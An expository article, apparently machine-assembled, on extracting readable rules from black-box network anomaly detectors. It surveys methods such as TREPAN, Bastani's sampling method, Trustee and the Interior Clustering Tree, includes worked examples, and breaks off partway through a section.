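# Extracting rules from black-box detectors by sampling near the decision boundary

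## What a black-box detector is and what rule extraction recovers

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that differ. Banks use these programs to find fraudulent payments, factories to find failing machines, and network operators to find intrusions. Many detectors are black boxes in practice, because a person can submit an input and see the result but has no usable explanation of why the program gave it. Rule extraction is a family of methods for producing such an explanation. An analyst submits many inputs to the detector, records the results, and fits readable if-then rules that reproduce them.

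In network security, an input is usually a flow, which summarizes one exchange between two machines as a list of numbers called features, such as its duration and mean packet size.

### Scores, thresholds and the normal region

Most detectors compute a numerical score f(x) for an input x and compare it with a fixed threshold φ. In *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) treat the score as an estimate of how probable x is among normal data, so a higher score means a more normal input, and the detector flags x when f(x) < φ. Much of the literature uses an anomaly score with the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality.

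The inputs that the detector accepts form its normal region, and the edge of that region, where the label changes, is the decision boundary. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal normal region as the smallest one that holds at least 1 − α of normal data, where α is the chosen share that may fall outside and cause false alarms. Raising the threshold φ shrinks the normal region, which tends to catch more attacks but also flag more harmless traffic. It also moves the boundary without any retraining, so extracted rules describe the detector only at the threshold used during extraction.

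A query is one input submitted to the detector to learn its label or its score. An analyst learns more from a score than from a label. Suppose φ is 0.20 and an analyst changes a flow slightly, so that its score drops from 0.31 to 0.24. An analyst who can see the scores knows that the change moved the flow towards the boundary. A detector that returns only labels gives "normal" both times, so the analyst learns nothing about direction until some change crosses the boundary.

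Three types of detector recur in this literature.

- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. After training on normal traffic it rebuilds unfamiliar flows badly, and *Kitsune* (2018), an intrusion detector built from many small autoencoders, uses the size of that reconstruction error as its signal.
- A one-class support vector machine fits a function that is positive on a simple region holding most of the data and negative elsewhere. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, let the user fix in advance what share of the data should fall outside.
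- An isolation forest cuts the data at random, again and again, until each point stands alone. Anomalies are few and different, as Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, puts it, so they need fewer cuts, and the average number of cuts over many random trees serves as the score.

Black-box detectors are opaque for different reasons. An autoencoder's boundary is implicit in its weights, and a one-class support vector machine computes its boundary from similarities to selected training points. Each tree in an isolation forest is readable, but the score averages over many trees.

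### Rules as an allowlist

A rule is a conjunction of limits on single features. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ano2Rule*, the journal version of the 2023 work, print this one: if ps_mean > 101.68 and iat_mean > 0.063, then normal. The two names stand for the mean packet size and the mean time between packets. Geometrically, each rule is a box with sides parallel to the feature axes, and a feature that the rule leaves out has no limit. A rule set C = {C₁, C₂, …} works as an allowlist. An input that satisfies at least one rule counts as normal, and an input that satisfies none counts as flagged:

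h(x) = "flagged" exactly when x ∉ C₁ and x ∉ C₂ and so on through the list.

The function h is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the detector. It can rarely match the detector exactly, because boxes fit curved or slanted boundaries badly. For example, if a detector accepts a flow whenever the sum of two features is below 10, its boundary is a diagonal line, which a rule set can only approximate with a staircase. Adding boxes makes the staircase finer but the list of rules longer. Rules with weighted sums would solve this case, but they are harder to interpret. *Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) excludes them because the network switches that run its rules would need extra calculations.

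Such a rule set is a global explanation, since it describes the detector's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation covers one decision, for example by ranking the features that contributed to a single alert. An allowlist can also help explain single decisions. A flow with a mean packet size of 60 falls below the first limit in the rule above, and the analyst can start from the size of the shortfall. It is harder to build a global explanation from local ones. Li and colleagues note that combining many local explanations into a nearly global one takes a lot of computation on large datasets and forces a trade-off between matching the detector and covering its inputs.

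Security teams want rules partly to explain alerts. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *IDSForge* that an alert may lead an operator to block a client, so the operator needs to know the reason for it before acting. A global rule set also lets a team check a detector before deploying it and look for accepted ranges that make no sense for the service it monitors.

Rules are also attractive because much existing equipment already runs on them. The Linux firewall tool iptables and the intrusion detection programs Snort and Suricata match traffic against written conditions. Li and colleagues loaded extracted rules into a programmable switch and reached about 100 gigabits per second. By their account, even very efficient detectors running outside the switch reach around 10. Rules deployed this way do the detecting themselves, so any mismatch with the original detector becomes a missed attack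 or a false alarm in live traffic. An evader can also learn from published limits which values pass as normal.

Fu and colleagues regard the mismatch as a reason to abandon extraction. Their system learns boxes directly from normal traffic and uses them both to detect and to explain, so there is no second model whose output could differ. This is reasonable for a team building a detector from scratch, but it helps less if the team already depends on a detector or bought one it cannot inspect, because the new rules would describe the new system, not the existing detector.

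### Agreement with the detector and agreement with the truth

A made-up example helps to distinguish four measures that are easy to confuse. It has ten network records and a rule set with one rule, which labels a record normal if its packet size is above 100 bytes and its duration is above 12 seconds.

| Record | Packet size (bytes) | Duration (s) | Truth | Detector | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
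| 1 | 420 | 30 | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 | 510 | 45 | normal | normal | normal |
| 3 | 260 | 18 | normal | normal | normal |
| 4 | 380 | 26 | normal | normal | normal |
| 5 | 150 | 14 | normal | normal | normal |
| 6 | 300 | 22 | attack | normal | normal |
| 7 | 240 | 11 | normal | normal | flagged |
| 8 | 70 | 20 | normal | flagged | flagged |
| 9 | 60 | 2 | attack | flagged | flagged |
| 10 | 45 | 1 | attack | flagged | flagged |

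Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the detector give the same label. They differ only on record 7, so fidelity is 9 in 10. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's label is correct. The rules are wrong on records 6, 7 and 8, so their accuracy is 7 in 10, while the detector's is 8 in 10. The rules repeat both of the detector's mistakes, the missed attack in record 6 and the false alarm in record 8. This is useful to someone trying to understand the detector, because rules that corrected its mistakes would misdescribe it.

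Precision and coverage apply to the rule itself. Its coverage is six of the ten records, and its precision is 100% because the detector accepts all six. Coverage can also mean the share of the detector's normal region that a whole rule set accepts. Here the detector accepts seven records and the rules accept six of those, or about 86%. A box that sits safely inside the normal region has high precision but incomplete coverage. Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, prefer to err this way and require rules with 100% precision. They argue that someone who asks how a flagged input could have passed should get an answer that always holds.

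Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other, but neither can substitute for the other. The rules can be wrong only where the detector is wrong or where the two disagree, so the rules' accuracy is at least the detector's accuracy plus the fidelity minus 1. In the table, that minimum is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, which is exactly the rules' accuracy. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from a neural network trained on heart-disease records. The trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis on 81.8%, so fidelity exceeded accuracy, as it does in the table. On a DNA data set, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% compared with 85.7%.

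### From reading weights to asking questions

Rule extraction began with neural networks, well before anyone applied it to intrusion detection. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. Research surged in the 1990s and then declined, which they tentatively attribute to fading interest in neural networks. It revived as interpretability became a concern again.

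Many of the early methods read the network's weights. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes the standard procedure of the time. It assumes that every unit is either on or off, and that a unit switches on when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than a set value, its bias. For each unit, the procedure searches for sets of incoming links whose combined weight is enough to guarantee that it switches on, and writes each set down as a rule. Chaining the rules from unit to unit links the network's inputs to its output. The number of possible sets doubles with every added link, so a unit with 30 links has over a billion. Even with a cap on the search, Towell and Shavlik ended up with about 300 rules for each of their real-world problems.

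*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem rather than a search through the network's weights. The network labels examples, and an ordinary learning algorithm fits rules to them. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) named this query-only approach "pedagogical" and methods that read the weights "decompositional". Both terms are still used, though "model-agnostic" is now the more common term for a method that needs only inputs and outputs.

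The query-only approach is useful for anomaly detectors because it doesn't require access to a model's weights. An isolation forest has no weights, and a detector inside a commercial product may have weights that only the vendor can see. However, the extracted rules are based only on the detector's outputs at the queried points, so they are guesses between those points.

### When the data lie on one side of the boundary

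The networks of the 1990s mostly learned from labelled examples of every class, so an extractor could start from data on both sides of the boundary. One-class detectors learn from normal data only, so their training data does not give an extractor that starting point. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do rarely represent everything that could go wrong.

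Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of its 50,000 training flows. A decision tree fitted to its labels has 49,950 normal examples and 50 flagged ones to learn from, and if the training data are clean, those 50 are false alarms that may look nothing like an attack. A tree that labels every input normal would match the detector on 99.9% of this data. Li and colleagues show in *Genos* that decision trees fitted to detectors' outputs on harmless traffic alone caught far fewer attacks than the detectors did.

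Researchers disagree about how much the few flagged training points can help. Barbado and colleagues treat the detector's labels as an ordinary two-class problem with very unequal classes. This is workable for a one-class support vector machine if the user has set the share of rejected training data high enough to produce a useful number of flagged points. Li and colleagues object to methods that rely on these points, because a good detector has a low false alarm rate and so flags very few of its training data. They seem right that a better detector's training data reveal less about where its boundary lies.

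They aim for rules that minimise the sum of two losses, one for disagreement with the detector on inputs from the normal distribution and one for disagreement on all other inputs. Drawing a box around all the training points that the detector accepts makes the first loss small on the training data, because the rules then agree with the detector on every one of those points. But the training data doesn't determine the second loss. The box might stop far short of the real boundary, or its empty corners might include large areas that the detector would flag. Finding out requires generating inputs in those places and querying the detector.

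Querying a detector with random inputs reveals little about its rules. Suppose the normal region spans half the possible range of each of 20 features. It then fills about one millionth of the whole space (0.5²⁰), so of a million inputs drawn uniformly from that space, only about one would land inside the region. The detector would flag nearly all the others, and most of those would be too far from the decision boundary to help locate it. To narrow down a limit on packet size or duration, an extractor needs inputs close to the boundary, on either side, and it has to find them without knowing where the boundary is.

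## Choosing queries and fitting a decision tree to the answers

### Bisecting the line between an accepted and a flagged input

An analyst who has one input that the detector accepts and one that it flags can use bisection to find a point where the straight line between them crosses the decision boundary. The analyst queries the midpoint of the line, then keeps the half whose ends have different labels, because that half must contain a crossing. Repeating this step halves the remaining stretch with every query, so ten queries locate a crossing to within 1/1,024 (1/2¹⁰) of the line's length.

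Suppose two flows differ only in mean packet size, which is 1,084 bytes in the accepted flow and 60 bytes in the flagged one, and the detector accepts such flows when the mean is above 100 bytes. The two sizes are 1,024 bytes apart, so ten bisection queries locate the threshold to within one byte.

| Query | Packet size (bytes) | Detector's label | Limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | normal | 60 and 572 |
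| 2 | 316 | normal | 60 and 316 |
| 3 | 188 | normal | 60 and 188 |
| 4 | 124 | normal | 60 and 124 |
| 5 | 92 | flagged | 92 and 124 |
| 6 | 108 | normal | 92 and 108 |
| 7 | 100 | flagged | 100 and 108 |
| 8 | 104 | normal | 100 and 104 |
| 9 | 102 | normal | 100 and 102 |
| 10 | 101 | normal | 100 and 101 |

Ten evenly spaced queries would have left a gap of 93 bytes, and ten random ones a gap of about 126 bytes on average. Most of those queries would be wasted, because once the detector has accepted a flow at 572 bytes, we can predict its label at 900 bytes. Queries close to the boundary are the most informative because the two labels are about equally likely there.

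Bisection finds only one crossing even if the line has several, so if the detector also accepts a narrow band of very small packets, the analyst may never notice. The limit it finds may also change with the other features. For example, it may be 100 bytes for flows lasting 30 seconds but 140 bytes for flows lasting two. Some midpoints are meaningless, since no protocol lies halfway between TCP (number 6) and UDP (number 17). Bisection also needs a flagged input to start from. If the normal data contain none, the analyst has to make one, for example by making a feature more extreme until the label changes.

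The detector's scores speed up the search. Suppose the threshold φ is 0.20, and the detector returns 0.26 at 124 bytes and 0.18 at 92 bytes. A straight line through those two points reaches 0.20 at 100 bytes, so the analyst can query there next instead of at the midpoint, 108. This works well when the score changes smoothly. An isolation forest's score stays flat between cuts and then jumps, so the straight-line estimate can be wrong, and plain bisection is safer.

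An analyst can also use the scores to find known inputs that are already close to the boundary, by sorting the accepted training flows by f(x) − φ and starting from the smallest values. To find which features move a flow's score most, the analyst can change each feature slightly, one at a time, and query again after each change. This takes 20 extra queries for a flow with 20 features.

### How queries help a tree to grow

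Bisection produces points on the boundary, but readers want rules, which most extraction methods get by fitting a decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one rule, so the paths that end in "normal" form a rule set.

CART, the standard algorithm, grows a tree greedily. At each node it tries every feature and every cut-off and keeps the split that best separates the labels. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a node's labels are, equals 2p(1 − p) for two classes, where p is the share of flagged inputs. It is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The gain of a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their sizes. Suppose a node holds 100 flows, 40 of them flagged, so its impurity is 0.48. A split on packet size puts 35 flagged flows in one child and the remaining 65 flows, 5 of them flagged, in the other.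 The children's weighted impurity is about 0.09, so the gain is about 0.39.

As a tree deepens, each node has less data to split. If each split halves the data, 1,000 flows shrink to about 31 per node after five levels, too few to place a cut-off reliably. An extractor can solve this with queries, making new inputs that satisfy all the limits on the path to a node and having the detector label them. The methods differ mainly in where they place these inputs.

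In 1994, Craven and Shavlik combined training examples with queries to learn conjunctive rules and "m-of-n" rules, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions are true. They found this more efficient than searching through possible rules, the usual method at the time. Two years later they applied the same idea to decision trees in an algorithm called TREPAN.

### TREPAN: placing queries where the data are

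TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. At each node, it then adds new inputs until it has at least 1,000, the minimum Craven and Shavlik chose. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, estimated with observed frequencies for discrete features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. It keeps only values that satisfy the splits above the node.

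At each step, TREPAN expands the node n with the highest reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node with 30% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.03, so it comes before a node with 5% of the inputs and 60% fidelity, which scores 0.02. For each split, TREPAN finds the best single condition and then tries adding others to form an m-of-n test. Such tests keep the tree small but make each node harder to read, because a 2-of-3 test is equivalent to three conjunctions joined by "or".

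TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there share a label. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments. Across four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits and 91.4% accuracy, compared with 155 splits and 90.3% for C4.5, a standard learner trained on the true labels. Part of the difference in size comes from TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which can combine several conditions in one split. Its 10 splits contained 36 conditions.

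TREPAN deliberately draws inputs from the training distribution. Craven (1996) argues in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that uniform sampling suits someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere. A small tree often cannot achieve that, so it should match the network best where real inputs occur. In tests on six data sets, uniform sampling clearly lowered fidelity on three and made little difference on the others. On the worst affected, a telephone data set, TREPAN used its splits on regions that contained almost no data.

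Without extra queries, TREPAN's fidelity fell on three data sets and barely changed on two, but rose considerably on the telephone data. Craven attributes the rise to the many dependencies among the telephone features. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so its queries included combinations that never occur in practice, and it fitted the tree to the neural network's labels for them. Network flows carry the same risk, because features such as duration, packet count and total bytes depend on each other.

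Craven also looked at where a tree and its network disagree. The network in this test controlled elevators by predicting the value of stopping and of continuing, then choosing the better action. A tree with four splits chose the same action in about 90% of states. Nearly all the disagreements were in states where the two predicted values were almost equal, near the network's decision boundary. This suggests that a tree can reproduce a model's overall behaviour and still place the boundary imprecisely. That matters for an intrusion detector because an attacker who wants to pass as normal needs to get only just inside the boundary.

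### Placing queries near the boundary on purpose

Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) developed ALBA (Active Learning-Based Approach), which extracts rules from support vector machines by adding points near the decision boundary. A support vector machine computes its boundary from certain training points, called support vectors, which typically lie close to it. ALBA generates new points near the support vectors, uses the machine to label them, and trains an ordinary rule learner on all the points. Martens and colleagues argue that most of the noise in a data set is near the boundary, so extra, consistently labelled points help a rule learner most there. On several public data sets, the added points made the rules more accurate and easier to understand.

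ALBA has to know which training points are support vectors, so it cannot work on a true black box. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) removes this requirement. It generates new points around the training points that the model scores with low confidence, then has the model label them. On 25 data sets, with neural networks, support vector machines and random forests as the black boxes, its rules had significantly higher fidelity and accuracy than those of ordinary rule learners. The equivalent starting points for an anomaly detector would be training flows that score just above φ.

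Fitting a tree to many points near the boundary places its cut-offs more precisely, but the tree may use splits on details that affect very little real traffic. TREPAN samples typical inputs instead, so its tree agrees with the detector on most traffic but can leave the cut-offs imprecise. That imprecision is acceptable to an analyst who wants to summarise the detector's usual behaviour, but probably not to someone who plans to load the rules into a firewall.

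### Bastani's method: equal numbers of queries for every split

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) introduced a better way to sample new inputs for a tree's deeper nodes. An earlier method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole space and discards those that do not reach a given node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws.

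Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by first fitting a mixture of bell curves (Gaussian distributions) to the training data. Within each component of the mixture the features are independent. A leaf of the tree is a box with limits sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ on each feature i, so the probability that component j produces a point inside the box is a simple product. The method reweights the components accordingly:

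w′ⱼ ∝ wⱼ × ∏ᵢ [G((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − G((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

Here wⱼ is the component's original weight, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are its mean and standard deviation for feature i, and G(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The method picks a component according to the new weights and draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the box's limits so that every draw lands inside the leaf.

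The method draws n new inputs for each leaf, labels them with the black box, and uses them to evaluate possible splits. It then splits the leaf with the highest Gini gain, and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size or no split has any gain. Leaves whose inputs all share a label have no gain, so later splits go to leaves that the decision boundary still crosses. Bastani and colleagues prove that as n grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited queries, though that tree may still differ from the black box.

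They measured fidelity on two-class problems with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the tree's positive labels that match the model's with the share of the model's positive labels that the tree reproduces. Their trees beat CART on all 12 pairings of data set and model that they list. Some margins were narrow, such as 0.957 against 0.945 for a random forest on breast cancer data, and others were wider, such as 0.900 against 0.818 for a forest on prostate cancer data.

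The extra queries also made the trees more repeatable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 20,000 samples per split, two trees shared on average 67% of their splits, compared with 25% for born-again trees. About a third of the splits still depended on the random draw. This matters to anyone who reads the rules as an explanation, because a tree that changes from run to run can support a different explanation each time.

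The diabetes model, a random forest trained on the records of 404 patients, also gave an early example of an extracted tree revealing a flaw. The tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The records supported this explanation because, within that group, patients with no previous visits had a higher rate of diabetes than patients with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from the people who were benefiting from it.

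### Trustee: many trees from the same data

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, applied tree extraction to intrusion detection with a system called Trustee. They considered the fidelity of TREPAN and Bastani's method too low for security work, and attributed this to fixing the size of the tree in advance. Trustee instead grows large trees and then prunes them.

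1. The black box labels the whole data set, usually its own training data.
2. Trustee draws a random sample, by default 30% of the data, and divides it into a training part and a test part.
3. It fits a CART tree to the training part and finds the test inputs on which tree and black box disagree.
4. It adds those inputs to the data again, with the black box's labels, so that they carry more weight in later rounds.
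5. After 50 rounds it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the k branches that classify the most inputs, by default 10.
6. It repeats the whole process 10 times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

Unlike the earlier methods, which create new inputs, Trustee queries the black box only on existing records. It therefore avoids the impossible combinations that misled TREPAN on the telephone data, but it learns nothing about how the black box behaves where there are no data.

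Jacobs and colleagues found that adding the disagreements back made their largest tree, with up to 1,491 nodes, about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by 2 to 3%, but made no difference to small trees. To check whether the last step was needed, they ran the process 50 times without it. Most of the trees agreed closely with each other, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

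### What Trustee found in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to models with public code and data. They reported the most detailed results for four models, each of which had performed very well in its original evaluation.

A neural network used the first 784 bytes of each session to separate VPN traffic from other traffic, with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee extracted a tree with three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test set. Those bytes reflected how the traffic had been recorded. All the non-VPN samples began with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN samples had none, so the same byte position held different fields in the two classes. Byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the others.

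To confirm this, Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes in the VPN samples and ran the network again.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes used in the tree had no effect, although the tree's rules implied that the network would then misclassify every VPN sample. The network had other shortcuts in the headers, and its performance collapsed only when the first 128 bytes were scrambled. The headers were the problem, as the tree indicated, but the network did not depend on the tree's three rules.

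Heartbleed is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a server send back parts of its memory. Several research groups had reported precision and recall above 99% on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used synthetic data set that includes this attack. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the result with a random forest. The full tree they extracted from the forest had 899 nodes, but its first split alone, on the size of the largest packet sent by the server, isolated every Heartbleed flow. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. The recorded attacks all kept their connections open between messages, which made both values unusually high.

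The test used 1,000 new Heartbleed flows, generated with the same tool, with the connection closed after each successful theft. The forest detected none of them. This is strong evidence that the forest had learned one recording of the attack. It is weaker evidence for the extracted rule, because the new flows still had large server packets and the tree's first split would have classed them as Heartbleed. The forest must also have relied on timing.

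The attack detector nPrintML used 4,480 features, most of them single bits from the headers of a flow's first five packets, and reached an F1 score of 0.999 on the same data set. The top splits of the decision tree fitted to its answers used bits of the "time to live" field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. Most attacks in the data set came from a Linux machine that starts the counter at 64, and one type came from a Windows machine that starts it at 128. The attacking machines were also outside the monitored network, while the harmless traffic came from inside. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and then other prominent ones, retraining the model each time. It still scored 0.990 with only the TCP options field left.

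They then ran the original model on about 4,000 flows from a university campus network, labelled by the intrusion detection program Suricata. The model identified none of the denial-of-service attempts and few of the port scans, for an average F1 score of 0.282. The tree also showed why the model missed most of the port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model recognised scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had a second packet.

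**Kitsune and the Mirai botnet.** This is the only case with an anomaly detector trained on normal traffic. Kitsune's published test used a simulated attack by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Kitsune's anomaly score, which is higher for less normal traffic, peaked at about 6.9 on harmless packets and 14 during the attack. A tree pruned to three branches explained 94% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.94), using only packet counts over two time windows. The score therefore depended mainly on traffic volume, and the simulated attack sent about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic.

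Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack's packets to reduce its volume. Kitsune's scores for the attack then fell into the range of harmless traffic, so a slower version of the attack would have gone undetected. The change also produced some unexplained high scores on harmless packets. Jacobs and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to Kitsune's performance on other attacks.

In all four cases, the researchers suspected a problem after examining the tree, then confirmed with a separate experiment that the detector was unreliable. The experiments were necessary because a tree with nearly perfect fidelity can still identify the wrong features, as the VPN and Heartbleed results show. Jacobs and colleagues stress that someone who knows networks has to interpret each tree, and that a tree with nothing suspicious in it does not prove a model sound. They also note that a handful of reproducible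 models can't represent the whole field. Kumar and Thing (2024) later applied Trustee to other deep-learning intrusion detectors, together with SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributes to a decision.

### When all the data are normal

Jacobs and colleagues extracted the Kitsune tree using 300,000 packets of harmless and attack traffic. Extraction fails without attack traffic because, if the detector accepts every input, the Gini impurity at the root is zero, no split can reduce it, and the tree is a single leaf labelled "normal".

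These methods do little better when the detector raises a few false alarms. If it flags 0.1% of normal inputs, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no flagged input at all, so Bastani's method would have almost nothing to split on. TREPAN stops splitting a node when 95% of its inputs share a label, so its tree would hardly grow. Trustee would give the flagged inputs more weight each time a tree misclassified them, but its pruning step keeps the branches that cover the most inputs, so a branch for rare flagged inputs would be among the first it removed.

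Drawing each feature separately produces some flagged inputs. One such input might combine the packet size of a large download with the duration of a single ping, which a good detector should flag. But each value still comes from roughly the range seen in normal traffic, so the extractor learns about odd combinations inside that range and very little about how far the normal region extends beyond it.

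Trustee and similar methods use the detector's labels throughout, so they need enough flagged inputs but not labels showing which inputs are truly attacks. Li and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that these methods suit only supervised models, for which labelled data of every class exist.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Rules Refine the Riddle* that most explanation methods for supervised models do not carry over to anomaly detectors, because the two kinds of model learn differently. Their method, GEAD, extracts rules from deep anomaly detectors, and they applied it to network intrusion detection and system logs. They used the rules to compare what a detector had learned with expert knowledge, to find differences between detectors, and to combine a detector's knowledge with that of experts. They also deployed GEAD in an industrial control system.

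In *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025) also work between pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary. They choose representative points from each of two classes and assign every training example to the nearest pair of representatives from opposite classes. Each pair defines a region containing a piece of the boundary, which a shallow tree describes. The method learns from labelled data, but a detector's labels could replace the true ones.

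On a large forest-cover data set, a single tree needed 691 leaves to reach 81% accuracy. Blachnik and colleagues matched that accuracy using 12 regions, each with a tree of about 27 leaves. This makes each decision easier to follow, but the whole model is not always smaller. On an electricity data set, the trees for 25 regions had about 26 leaves each, or roughly 650 in total, while the single tree had 550.

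Dividing the problem into regions could suit network traffic well, because web browsing, email and file transfers look very different, and a short list of limits might describe each one. With a one-class detector, however, every pair lacks its flagged example, so the regions have to come from the normal data alone. This is possible if a tree splits on the detector's scores instead of its labels.

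## Dividing normal data into regions before the boundary search

A single box around all normal data fits badly when the data form several clusters, such as a server's web, email and database traffic. Suppose web flows average 900 to 1,100 bytes per packet and last 1 to 5 seconds, while database flows average 100 to 200 bytes per packet and last 50 to 60 seconds. A box around both groups runs from 100 to 1,100 bytes and from 1 to 60 seconds. The two groups fill about 3% of it, and a rule that accepts everything inside the box would also accept a 30-second flow averaging 500 bytes per packet, which resembles neither service.

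More features make this worse. If two clusters each span a tenth of the box along every feature, they fill 2% of a two-feature box, 0.2% of a three-feature box, and almost none of a 20-feature box.

### Clustering the data and boxing each cluster

Barbado and colleagues use several smaller boxes. They adapted a method that Núñez, Angulo and Català published in 2002 for ordinary support vector machines. One version of their adaptation works as follows.

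1. Group the accepted training points with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. The first round uses k = 1.
2. Draw a box around each cluster, using the points furthest from its centre.
3. Check whether any box contains a training point that the detector flags.
4. If one does, add a cluster and start again. Otherwise, turn every box into a rule.

The 2002 method turns each clean box into a rule as soon as it finds one, removes the points inside, and starts again with the remaining points as one cluster. A third version splits a cluster in two only if its box contains a flagged point. All three make separate rules for each combination of values of categorical features, such as network protocol, and delete any box that lies inside a larger one.

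Barbado and colleagues tested the three versions on one-class support vector machines with six data sets, including earthquake, census and vehicle-tracking data. They counted only rules with 100% precision on the training data. On average, the splitting version's rules covered 83% of the points they were meant to explain, compared with 54% for the version in the list and 28% for an ordinary decision tree fitted to the detector's labels. The extra coverage made the rules much harder to read. The splitting version averaged 287 rules with 29 conditions each, while the tree averaged 8 rules with about 6 conditions.

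Perfect precision on the training data is also weak evidence of how the rules perform between the training points. When Barbado and colleagues generated artificial points close to representative training points, the labels from the splitting version's rules matched the detector's on only 58% of them.

Flagged training points are the method's only evidence that a box is too large. Without any, the version in the list stops after its first round with one box around all the data, and the splitting version stops with two boxes. Barbado and colleagues avoided this by letting their detectors reject up to about 10% of the training data. With a detector that raises few false alarms, the number of boxes would depend on where the few flagged points fell.

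Li and colleagues ran the method on four detectors trained on normal traffic from CIC-IDS2017, and its rules caught at most 2.2% of the attacks, as one would expect from boxes that are far too large.

### The Interior Clustering Tree

Li and colleagues use the detector's scores to decide where to divide the data and when to stop, so they need no flagged points. Their Interior Clustering Tree is a version of CART. It needs one query per training flow, to get the flow's score, and no artificial inputs. At each node N, it chooses the feature and cut-off with the largest gain:

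gain = I(N) − (|Nₗ|/|N|) × I(Nₗ) − (|Nᵣ|/|N|) × I(Nᵣ)

Here |N| is the number of flows at the node, and Nₗ and Nᵣ are the groups that go left and right. The index I is again the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), but p is now the mean score f(x) of the flows in the group instead of the share that are flagged.

Take four flows, all of which the detector accepts because its threshold is 0.2.

| Flow | Mean packet size (bytes) | Duration (s) | Score |
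|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 0.9 |
| C | 150 | 5 | 0.5 |
| D | 200 | 45 | 0.5 |

The mean score is 0.7, so the index at the node is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A cut at 550 bytes separates A and B, with an index of 0.18, from C and D, with an index of 0.50. Their average is 0.34, so the gain is 0.08. A cut at 20 seconds pairs A with C and B with D. Both pairs still have a mean of 0.7, so the gain is zero. A tree that used labels would find no gain from any cut, because all four labels are "normal".

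The formula simplifies to

gain = 2 × (|Nₗ|/|N|) × (|Nᵣ|/|N|) × (pₗ − pᵣ)²

where pₗ and pᵣ are the mean scores on the two sides. In the example, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. It is exactly twice the reduction in variance that a standard regression tree maximises. The Interior Clustering Tree therefore chooses the same splits as a regression tree fitted to the detector's scores, and its novelty lies in treating the leaves as clusters. The simplified formula also shows that the scores need not be probabilities, which is useful for detectors such as autoencoders that produce errors on some other scale.

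The tree stops splitting a node when any of three conditions holds:

- the node contains a single flow;
- the scores of any two flows at the node differ by less than a small constant ε;
- the node is at the maximum depth τ.

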